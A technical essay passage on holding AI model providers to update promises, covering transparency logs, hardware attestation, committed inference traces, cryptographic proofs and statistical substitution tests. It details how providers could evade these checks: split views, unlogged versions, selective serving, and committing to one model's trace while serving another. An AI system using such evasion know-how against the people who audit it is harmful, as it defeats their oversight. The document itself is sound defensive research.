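A digest of the weights would probably have revealed none of these bugs. The second and third arose in the software that ran the weights or in steps after the weights had been applied. It is less clear whether a digest would have revealed the first, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the servers for long inputs held the same weights as the others. Anthropic attributes the poor answers to infrastructure bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers can't verify either claim.

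Anthropic runs behavioural benchmarks on new versions and releases them to small groups first, but its tests also failed to detect the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A promise to keep scores within a tolerance might therefore have appeared to hold throughout August while some customers were getting clearly worse answers. An average over all requests is especially likely to hide a fault that affects a few people repeatedly.

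Requiring identical outputs would have created a different problem. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for equal quality across them, which is easier to achieve than identical text. When it fixed the sampling bug, it also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, and warned that this might slightly change which tokens the model considers. A provider that had promised never to change its outputs would have had to break that promise to make the same fix.

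### What an update promise must name

A promise about a hosted model therefore has to name several things besides the digest of the original weights:

- The files in use: the digests of any quantised copy, adapter, tokenizer and conversation template that the provider loads, and the recipe if it quantises the weights while loading them.
- The instructions: the provider's system prompt and the default amount of reasoning. The provider can commit to a secret prompt by hashing it together with a random string.
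- The routing: which other models may answer, for which kinds of request, and whether the reply will name them.
- The computation: the numerical precision, the sampling settings, the filters and the release of the serving software.
- The behaviour: the tasks, the scoring method, the number of runs and the largest change that the provider will allow.

The provider does not have to freeze everything on this list. It will want to fix bugs and respond to new kinds of misuse, so it might promise to keep the files unchanged and to announce any changes to the filters. The behavioural limit would then apply to the whole system, whatever caused a change.

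For the buyer in the supply agreement, the most useful tasks are the trials it ran before signing. Suppose it gave the supplier's agent 200 valid claims, and the agent accepts each one independently with 80% probability. The difference in acceptance rate between two runs of an unchanged agent would then have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A tolerance of 1 point would produce frequent false alarms, so the buyer would have to accept a wider one or test many more claims. It should also set separate limits for the kinds of claim it cares about most, since acceptance of one kind could drop sharply while the average stayed the same.

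## Public append-only logs of model versions

A transparency log of model versions is harder to tamper with than a page on the provider's website. The provider can edit a web page or show different visitors different pages, so users can't rely on one for the complete list of versions they need. If a log's operator removes or alters an entry, anyone who kept a short summary of the earlier list can detect the change. These checks take little computation because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree.

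### A Merkle tree over eight versions

A Merkle tree reduces a list of any length to a single digest, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the usual definition. Suppose a log has eight entries, V₁ to V₈, each describing one version of a model. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains:

```
                       R₈
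               /                \
          N₁₋₄                    N₅₋₈
         /      \                /      \
     N₁₋₂      N₃₋₄          N₅₋₆      N₇₋₈
     /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    L₁  L₂    L₃  L₄        L₅  L₆    L₇  L₈
```

Each L is the hash of one entry, so L₆ = H(0 ‖ V₆). Each N is the hash of the two digests below it, so N₅₋₆ = H(1 ‖ L₅ ‖ L₆), and the root is R₈ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈). The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off the pair of digests inside a node as an entry.

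The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed summary, called the tree head, is tiny. Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* shows a sample for a log of 109,482 entries, with one line each for the log's name, size and root, followed by the signatures.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. A user who holds V₆ and the tree head needs only three digests from the log: L₅, N₇₋₈ and N₁₋₄. The user's software then works up the tree:

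1. L₆ = H(0 ‖ V₆)
2. N₅₋₆ = H(1 ‖ L₅ ‖ L₆)
3. N₅₋₈ = H(1 ‖ N₅₋₆ ‖ N₇₋₈)
4. R₈ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈)

If the result equals the root in the tree head, V₆ is in the log. The operator would have to find a hash collision to fake a proof for an entry that isn't there.

The proof contains one digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the list adds one level. A proof for a list of n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a proof for a list of a million entries needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Downloading the hashes of all the entries would take 32 MB.

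### Checking that the log has only grown

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Suppose a customer saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and its root was R₆ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₆). The log now has eight. The customer asks for N₁₋₄, N₅₋₆ and N₇₋₈ and makes two calculations:

- H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₆), which should equal the saved root R₆;
- H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ H(1 ‖ N₅₋₆ ‖ N₇₋₈)), which should equal the new root R₈.

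Both calculations use the same two digests, N₁₋₄ and N₅₋₆, which together fix the first six entries. If the operator had rewritten V₃ in the meantime, N₁₋₄ would have a new value. Sending the new value would make the first comparison fail, and sending the old one would make the second fail. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof needs at most one digest more than the longest inclusion proof, so a proof for a million entries needs at most 21 digests.

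### Split views, witnesses and monitors

An operator can pass both checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. It can show one customer a log with one digest for version 2.0 and show everyone else a log with a different digest. Both logs are append-only and produce valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks cannot detect such a split view, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

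Users can expose a split view by comparing tree heads. In the log that Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed for the programming language Go, each user's software keeps the last tree head it received and stops with an error if a new one is inconsistent with it. An attacker who has shown somebody a false log must then keep showing it to that person, and to nobody else. Users could also compare tree heads through intermediaries. By 2024 Valsorda considered both methods inadequate against an attacker who has taken over the whole system. The first method doesn't protect new users, who have no saved tree head, and few people will take the trouble to use the second.

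Valsorda's preferred solution is a network of witnesses. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed, asks for a consistency proof when a new one appears, and countersigns only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Users' software accepts a tree head only if at least M of N named witnesses have signed it. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting logs, so an operator needs at least 2M − N dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With a three-of-five rule, one dishonest witness is enough. A four-of-five rule raises that to three, but the log stops working whenever two witnesses are offline.

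Log entries may be false, and witnesses do not read them. Monitors read them to find entries that should not be there. A monitor has to download every entry at least once, even if it tracks only one model. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry, so a dishonest operator could leave out the entry the monitor needs.

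### From DigiNotar to Rekor

The first widely used transparency logs followed a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that tell a browser which public key belongs to which website. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for google.com. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until somebody published it on 28 August.

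Google could not have found this certificate by searching, because there was no public list of what DigiNotar had signed. DigiNotar's own records were little help, because the intruder controlled the servers that held them and had tampered with them. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar did not report the attack immediately, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, and soon went bankrupt.

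Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that website owners can look for any they did not request. Blauzvern, in *The Architecture of Accountability*, dates the first public log to 2013 and Chrome's logging requirement to 2015. All major browsers now require logging. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate secretly, though they don't prevent a certificate authority from issuing one.

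Developers have since applied the same structure to software. The Go checksum database records a hash for each version of each public module (a package of source code). Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets, so even a module's author cannot change a version after releasing it. *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* explains that the database stores the hash when anyone first uses the version. It then gives the same hash to every later user. Binary transparency applies the idea to finished programs, including the built-in software of Google's Pixel phones and of the USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick. Rekor, the Sigstore log that many model publishers use when signing, records signatures.

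The logs differ in who can tell that an entry is false:

| Log | Main contents of an entry | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A certificate for a website | The website's owner |
| Go checksum database | Module, version and hash | Anyone, by looking for a version with two hashes |
| USB Armory | Source code version, build tools and hash of the program | Anyone, by building the program again |
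| Rekor | Identity, certificate and signature | The owner of the identity |

Rekor's arrangement works well against a thief who signs in a publisher's name, but it is much less useful against a publisher that breaks its own promise, because only the publisher can recognise a wrong entry. A log that holds providers to promises about updates should be more like Go's, in which outsiders can find contradictions. *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* describes a program, run since 2020 by someone who does not work for Google, that checks the Go database for inconsistent information and duplicate hashes.

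### Who claims what in a log of model versions

Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a guide that accompanies Google's log software, sets out the questions to answer before building a log. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer acts on it in a way they would not if it were false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter acts if it turns out to be false. The claimant must sign the claim, and it must be possible to disprove the claim if it is false.

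In a log of model versions, the provider is the claimant. In the supply agreement described earlier, the buyer is a believer, since it keeps trading on the strength of its trials with the supplier's agent. The arbiter could be a court, a regulator or the buyer itself, if it can leave the agreement. The verifier depends on the claim, and a provider that advertises a public log of its models is really making several:

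| Provider's claim | Who can check it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Each version has only one digest | Anyone | The log |
| We log each change 30 days before it takes effect | Anyone | The log and dated tree heads |
| The digest and settings in the entry describe this version | An auditor | The files and settings |
| We serve only versions that are in the log | An auditor, or users with suitable hardware evidence | Evidence from the running servers |

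The public can check the first two claims, although the second check covers only the start dates the provider states. The log helps least with the last claim, which matters most to the buyer.

The choice of verifier also depends on whom the log is meant to guard against. In an example from Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a phone maker logs its software updates, and its own security team checks that the hashes and version numbers are right. This check would reveal a thief using the company's key. With a promise about model updates, the provider itself may break the promise, so someone else has to check.

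The provider can run the log itself as long as the witnesses are independent. Trillian notes that the signature on the tree head then covers every entry, so the provider doesn't have to sign each one. But a provider that runs its own log can refuse to answer awkward requests. A requester can't prove that the log failed to send a proof, so the arbiter may have to use judgement.

### What an entry should contain

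Suppose the provider in the supply agreement keeps its weights unchanged until 1 July and then prepares new ones. It promised 30 days' notice, so on 10 July it logs an eighth version that will start on 9 August:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | negotiator | The name that customers use in their requests |
| Version | 8 | Lets anyone look for a version with two digests |
| Digest | The digest of the manifest | Fixes the weights and other model files in use |
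| Serving configuration | A commitment to the list of settings | Fixes the system prompt, precision, routing, sampling and filters |
| Start date | 9 August, 00:00 UTC | States when the first customer will receive this version |
| Previous entry | L₇ | Identifies the version it replaces |

The start date is only the provider's statement, but others can confirm when the provider logged the entry. For example, if witnesses date their countersignatures, and the entry is missing from a tree head dated 9 July but present in one dated 10 July, others can date the notice to within a day. The start date should be when the first customer receives the new version, because providers often release versions gradually. If it were the end of the rollout, some customers could receive the new weights before the notice period ended.

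Each new entry includes a reference to the one it replaces, so the entries for each model form a single chain. If two entries are listed as replacing version 7, a monitor can see that the provider is either serving two versions under one name or has made a mistake. If the provider returns to version 7 after a failed update, it adds a new entry with the old version number and digest and a new start date. This follows the rule of one digest per version. The provider must also add an entry when it redirects an alias to another snapshot.

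The serving configuration needs its own field because the weights alone do not identify a hosted system. *Safety cases we can check together* gives the example of SpaceXAI's "For You" recommendation engine, where publishing the running weights "would not even pin which system was released". Settings also change more often than weights, and separate fields let a monitor see immediately that a provider has changed a filter but kept the same model.

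### Closed weights and hidden digests

A provider that keeps its weights private can log a hiding commitment in place of the plain digest:

C = H(digest of the manifest, r),

where r is a long random string that the provider keeps secret. An auditor who visits the provider hashes the files, receives r, recomputes C and compares it with the public entry.

For the weights, the commitment's main advantage over a plain digest is that the provider can use a different r for each product name, so outsiders cannot tell when two products share the same weights. The commitment is more important for the serving configuration, which is easier to guess. For instance, only a few levels of numerical precision are common, and anyone with a leaked system prompt could use a plain digest to test whether the prompt was current.

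If the weights don't change between entries, the provider should reuse the old value of C, because a new random string r would make the same model look like a new one. The provider also has to keep r safe, and its promise should count a failure to open the commitment as a breach. Otherwise, the provider could avoid an embarrassing audit by claiming to have lost r.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more elaborate commitment for training data, based on a zero-knowledge set. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the committed set without revealing the rest. This would help in a copyright dispute only if the developer had committed to the data it actually used.

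### Unlogged versions and unread logs

The simplest way to evade the log is to serve a version without logging it. With downloaded models, the user's software can prevent this by hashing the files and refusing to load any that are not in the log, much as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. Customers of a hosted model have no files to check. In the supply agreement example, the provider could start using new weights on 2 July, log nothing, and leave version 7 as the latest entry. Every inclusion and consistency proof would still be valid. Detecting the change requires evidence from the servers or from someone with access to them.

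A log is also of little use if nobody reads it. transparency.dev compares an unmonitored log to a shop's security cameras with nobody watching the screens. The recording may help after the theft is discovered, but it doesn't stop the thief. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how Go module maintainers can get an immediate alert when an unexpected version of their module appears. The buyer in the example could set up a similar alert for the supplier's model.

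Storage should not be an obstacle. If each entry took 1 KB, a log of a million model versions would take 1 GB, and a laptop could search it for duplicate digests and late notices. It would be harder to find people willing to investigate what an alert means. The buyer would have to repeat its trials to find out whether the new agent will reject more of its claims.

### Old tree heads

An attacker who controls the connection between a user and the log can keep sending an old tree head. Its signatures are genuine, but the user will not learn about newer entries. A consistency proof doesn't help, because it compares two tree heads and the user has only one.

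The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design for software update systems, defends against two attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old release as if it were new. TUF puts a version number in each signed list of files, and the user's software refuses any list with a lower number than one it has already accepted. In a freeze attack, the attacker prevents the user from seeing anything new. TUF counters this with the expiring statement mentioned earlier, a small signed file that points to the current lists. The user's software raises an error if it can't get a fresh one.

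Both defences can be adapted to a model log. The number of entries can serve as the version number, so the software rejects any tree head with a lower version number than the last one it accepted. Witnesses can countersign a tree head every day, even if the log has no new entries, and the software can reject any tree head whose countersignatures are more than 24 hours old. If the clock on the buyer's computer is right, an attacker could then hide a new entry for at most a day, and the buyer would still have at least 29 of its 30 days' notice.

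A fresh tree head does not show that a version is the latest. Version 7 remains in the log after the provider adds version 8, so its inclusion proof is still valid. A hub that wanted to keep users on the old version could send them this proof with today's tree head. To detect this, the user's software has to read the later entries or use a verifiable map, which links each model name to its current entry and can prove that the link is correct. TUF's signed statement of which version is current would also work if the publisher had to log each statement.

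### When the log is down

If software installs files even when it can't reach the log, checking the log is nearly worthless, because an attacker can block the connection and then supply whatever files they like. Cox and Valsorda therefore made a failed lookup stop the installation of a Go module. This is less convenient for developers, who have to list their private modules in advance as exceptions or turn off the check.

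Certificate Transparency is more lenient. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that serves as a receipt. The browser can accept the receipt immediately, and anyone who has seen it can later request an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues chose this approach so that network problems wouldn't delay users. However, a dishonest log can issue a receipt, leave out the entry, and get caught only if somebody later asks for the proof.

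For downloaded models, it is better to supply the inclusion proof with the files, as Sigstore does. Valsorda describes a small text file that contains the proof, the tree head and the witnesses' countersignatures, which the user's software can check offline. If the log goes down, publishers can't release new versions, but users can still load the old ones, so the software can safely refuse any model without a proof.

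A stored proof can't show that no newer version exists, so a strict rule requiring fresh tree heads would still stop work during a long outage. The buyer might reasonably let the supplier's agent continue for a day without a fresh tree head and then pause new orders. The buyer should never accept an unlogged version. Even a provider that needs to fix a dangerous fault can log the new version within seconds and serve it immediately. It may have to break a promise of 30 days' notice, but it can still disclose every change as promised.

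### Logs for models in late 2026

Model publishers such as IBM already use Rekor, but mainly as a log of signatures. A Rekor entry does not have to include a start date or a serving configuration, or identify the entry it replaces. Publishers that prefer long-lived keys could use Sigsum, which logs signatures made with keys that publishers manage themselves.

The website transparency.dev lists AI models among the present uses of transparency logs, whereas Blauzvern, a core maintainer of Sigstore, puts them under "Future Domains". The two are probably referring to different kinds of logging. Signatures on downloadable models are already logged, but a log of every version that a provider releases or serves is still a proposal.

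No major provider of hosted models appears to keep such a log. Providers instead document versions on ordinary web pages, such as the Anthropic and OpenAI pages described earlier. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* notes that Google's documentation for Gemini similarly distinguishes stable, preview, experimental and "latest" names.

Some companies already log their own statements to their users. Apple and WhatsApp, for example, keep transparency logs of their messaging users' public keys, so that the company cannot secretly give someone a false key for a contact. A provider could build a model log by adapting Blauzvern's published demonstration log, which records the name, version and checksum of software packages and runs without a dedicated server. The provider would have to add the missing fields, and it would also need a network of independent witnesses, which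 Valsorda calls the one part of a transparency system that "you can't build alone".

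## Showing that a hosted model is the one in the log

To rely on a log entry, customers of a hosted model need evidence that connects its digest with the provider's running servers. Four kinds are available, at very different costs:

| Evidence | What the customer must trust | Cost | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever has checked the server's software | Slower loading, little afterwards | Yes |
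| Commit and audit | The auditor's reference values or copy of the weights | About 2–14% more computing | Mostly only with an auditor inside the company |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | Roughly 40–95 times the computing for each reply proved | Yes, in some systems |
| Statistical test | The reference replies | Cents per test | Only by comparison with the model's earlier replies |

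The hard case is selective serving, in which the provider runs the promised model for some customers and a different one for the rest. An auditor who happens to get the promised model finds nothing wrong.

### Hardware attestation

A server with measured boot hashes each program before starting it. A security chip holds a running digest m and updates it at every step:

m<sub>new</sub> = H(m<sub>old</sub> ‖ digest of the next program)

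The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they started. The chip signs this value with a key that the chip's maker has certified, and the customer's software compares the signed value with the expected one. Some companies run the model inside an enclave, an isolated part of the machine that the rest of the server's software cannot read or change.

These measurements end once the machine has started, and the server reads the weights from disk only afterwards. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in enclaves, explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026) how its tool Modelwrap closes this gap. The hardware measures a digest of the weights, along with the software that will check them:

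1. Modelwrap downloads a particular version of a model and packs the files into a read-only disk image, in a way that others can repeat exactly.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree over them, with a root of 32 bytes.
3. Tinfoil puts the root on the command line that starts the operating system. The hardware measures that command line, so the signed attestation covers the root.
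4. Whenever the server reads a block, a standard part of Linux called dm-verity hashes it and works up the tree. If the result differs from the root, the read fails.

The checks add little overhead. The tree adds about 0.8% to the storage, and Tinfoil needed 13 minutes to prepare Kimi K2, a 554 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, but once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed.

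dm-verity checks every read from the disk, so it detects later changes that a single signature check after download would miss. But it does not check the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. The customer relies on the measured software not to alter them, add an adapter or forward the request to another machine, so somebody has to read that software's code.

The root in the attestation is the digest of a disk image, so it will not match the manifest's digest in the log. The provider would have to add the root to the log entry. Anyone can run Modelwrap on an open model's public files to confirm that both digests correspond to the same weights, but an auditor has to run this check for a closed model.

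A customer can tell whether closed weights have changed without an auditor. Tinfoil notes that a company can build the image from private weights, and that the root in the attestation changes if the company swaps them. Suppose the supplier's agent in the supply agreement described earlier ran on such a server during the buyer's trials. If the root is still the same in June, the agent is using the weights that the buyer tested, so the buyer can check a freeze without ever seeing the weights.

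The customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for example from timing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for other methods. Physical access is another weakness. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that its H100 chips protect against. This exclusion matters little if the customer fears an outside hacker, but it matters more if the provider itself wants to break its promise, because the provider may have the servers in its own building.

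Song also objects that attestation ties the provider to certain GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That would be awkward for Anthropic, which runs Claude on several kinds of chip. The objection seems too strong for TPUs, since noze describes a Google service, Private AI Compute, that attests its TPU servers. Google compares the servers' measurements with "internal reference values", which helps it keep tampered machines out of the service, but outsiders need published values to check whether Google is keeping a promise.

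Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, combines attestation with a public log. In 2024 Apple promised to publish the measurements of all the code its servers run, and a user's device sends data only to a server whose measurements are in the log. A log of code covers the weights only if the measured software contains them or checks them against a digest, as Modelwrap does. Anyone who wanted to hold Apple to a particular model would first have to establish that its software does one of these.

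### Committing to a record before the audit

A provider without special hardware can commit to a record of its computation when it sends a reply, then reveal parts of the record if an auditor challenges it. The record, or trace, contains intermediate numbers that the model calculates while producing each token. The provider must commit before it knows which parts the auditor will ask to see.

In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, Carrone, Kingston and colleagues present a protocol of this kind for open-weight models. The provider returns a short receipt with each reply and reveals the trace of its computation only when challenged. The customer then checks the trace on an ordinary processor against the committed weights, the serving configuration and the rule for choosing tokens. Recording the trace adds 12–14% to the provider's work, and a routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token.

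A smaller record means less work for the provider. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at one layer of the model. It builds a Merkle tree over these records and sends the root with the reply. The auditor picks tokens at random, and the provider opens their records. A scoring rule then compares the features with reference values from the promised model, using a public library of 96 test prompts.

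This added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time. The test rejected all 17 substitutes and none of the 112 honest runs. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 2.6%.

Committing first makes substitution much easier to catch. In an earlier method, SVIP, the verifier asks for evidence after the provider has replied, so a dishonest provider can serve a cheaper model and send only the verifier's question to the promised one. All 11 substitutes that Liu tried passed a check of this type, but the new method caught them all.

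A provider can still pass by running both models, serving the replies of one and committing to the trace of the other. Liu does not claim to detect this. On the one system tested, running the promised model for the commitment took about 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save almost no money by cheating this way. This argument doesn't cover a provider with another motive. In the supply agreement, a provider might pay to run both models because it wanted to please a large customer by giving it a tougher negotiator.

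The tests also provide little evidence about small updates. Liu's substitutes were mostly smaller models or models from other families, and the largest promised model had 9 billion weights. The comparison most like an update was between Gemma-2-2B and the version Google trained to follow instructions. On an older scoring scale, this pair scored about twice the threshold, closer to passing than Liu's other ordinary substitutes for that model. A routine update might change the features much less.

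In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to the whole trace and open a few random paths from the output back to the input. With Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took 12. A few paths can miss a substitution, so the method relies on repeated audits and on penalties for providers that get caught. The customer has no copy of the weights, so the provider must include the ones on each path, which make up about half of the 3.4 MB it sends. A company that keeps its weights secret would therefore disclose a few more of them at every audit.

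Auditors who hold the weights can use less demanding methods. In *TOPLOC*, Ong et al. compress a model's internal values into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and an auditor with the same weights recomputes the values and checks that they match. They report no errors in their tests. A related method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from two output tokens, according to a summary from the research programme MATS. Song points out that customers of a closed model cannot use such methods, because they lack the weights, the hidden parts of the prompt and the random seed used to choose tokens. An auditor working inside the company could have all three.

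### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need for an auditor or a trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then sends the customer a proof that those weights produce the reply when given the customer's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

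*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could tie a deployed model to its test results. The provider's proof of its benchmark scores includes a digest of the weights. Later proofs about ordinary replies include the same digest, so a customer can confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The provider can also "predict, then prove", sending the reply at once and the proof later, or only if a customer challenges that reply. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models.

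The obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one inference with Llama-2-7B when Anchuri and colleagues ran it. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 86 tokens per minute with Google's Gemma 3. Short texts take more time per token. Using the same software, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small on a conventional processor, and going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the time by a factor of only about 1.8.

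Three systems from the second half of 2026 are much faster, each on a single GPU. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for open-weight models. The company Attestable published early results in August, and noze examined them.

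| System | Model tested | Tokens proved per second | Proof size (MB) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | 110 | 19 | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 141 | 19 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 | 4.6–8.3 | 0.2–0.6 seconds |

The Attestable figures deserve the least confidence. The company has not named its proof system, and in August noze found nothing public that would let others repeat the measurements.

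FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Few customers would pay that for every reply. But if a provider proved only one reply in 1,000, chosen at random after it had sent them all, proving would add only about 9% to its computing, even at 94 times the GPU time.

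A customer also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic and its collaborators proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics. Those guarantees don't cover the fast checking program, although it gave the same result as the slower Lean version on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system.

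#### Proving the model that customers actually use

These systems prove computations by a modified version of the model. A proof needs one exact answer, which the floating-point arithmetic of commercial servers does not guarantee. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. The two versions' outputs often differ. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model, and no reply matched that model's preferred token at every position.

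That result is unsurprising, because Solberg reports that FlashProve disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, every token in a 100-token reply would match with probability 0.932<sup>100</sup>, or about once in 1,100 replies. An honest provider that served the ordinary model would therefore fail nearly every challenge under the strict rule, which requires every token to match. FlashProve also has a looser rule that tolerates some deviations, but passing it is weaker evidence that the hosted model is the one in the log.

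A provider could serve the whole-number model to everyone instead. Solberg found that this changed two Qwen3 models' scores on two standard benchmarks by less than 2 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity rose by 8.3%. The provider would have to switch before promising to keep the model the same, since switching alters the outputs.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other restrictions of FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and does not support choosing tokens at random. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token, though according to Ticong, checking all of them made no measurable difference to speed. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve for Claude.

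Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling and where the model stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

FlashProve raises a different problem for a log because the provider has to renew the commitment after about 16 million requests, repeating a preparation that takes 39 minutes. If the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one, outsiders cannot tell the renewal from a change of weights. The provider would need to prove that both commitments are to the same weights, or have an auditor confirm it.

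Song proposes to prove replies from the ordinary floating-point model. The server runs as usual and records intermediate results. A separate program later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the program checks k random pieces, the chance of missing every wrong piece is

(1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>.

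With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2<sup>−105</sup>. A provider that prepared 2<sup>64</sup> versions of its proof in search of a lucky selection would still have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

The weakness is in the choice of σ. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. These limits prevent a provider from sending whole replies to a cheaper model, but they offer the buyer less protection, because a few tokens can decide whether the supplier's agent accepts a claim. Lowering both limits to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The design is also at an early stage. Its full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

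### Tests on the replies alone

Customers can test a model through its ordinary interface without the provider's help. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered some kinds of question very differently in June 2023 than in March. Such a comparison can show that behaviour changed, but not whether the weights or the serving stack caused the change.

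Later methods test whether two sets of replies could come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples from a hosted model with samples from a reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests. In that case the test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, or the provider could recognise them and answer with the right model.

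Honest providers make such tests difficult, because they choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and system prompts, often without saying so. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tries to separate these differences from substitution. The tester runs the promised model on each reply and calculates how surprising every token is, where the surprise s is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The reply's score is

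z = Σ(s − E) / √(Σv),

where E and v are the average and the variance of the surprise that the model itself would produce at that position. The tester picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which absorbs most honest differences in settings. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, the provider fails.

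TokenRhythm tried this on 26 honest services. Each test used 200 requests that resembled an ordinary user's and cost less than 16 cents in total. The method wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often it detected a service that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
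| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to updates, since Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of a model of the same size. At a 25% share, the test usually detected it when it came from one host, but hardly ever when it came from the other. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not improve detection of the developer's version at a 10% share. A customer could therefore run this test on 200 or 400 replies without noticing that some came from an older model.

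In a more controlled setting, *API-TAIL* reports that Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. TokenRhythm adapted both methods itself and set their alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, so the result does not show that they fail under the conditions they were designed for.

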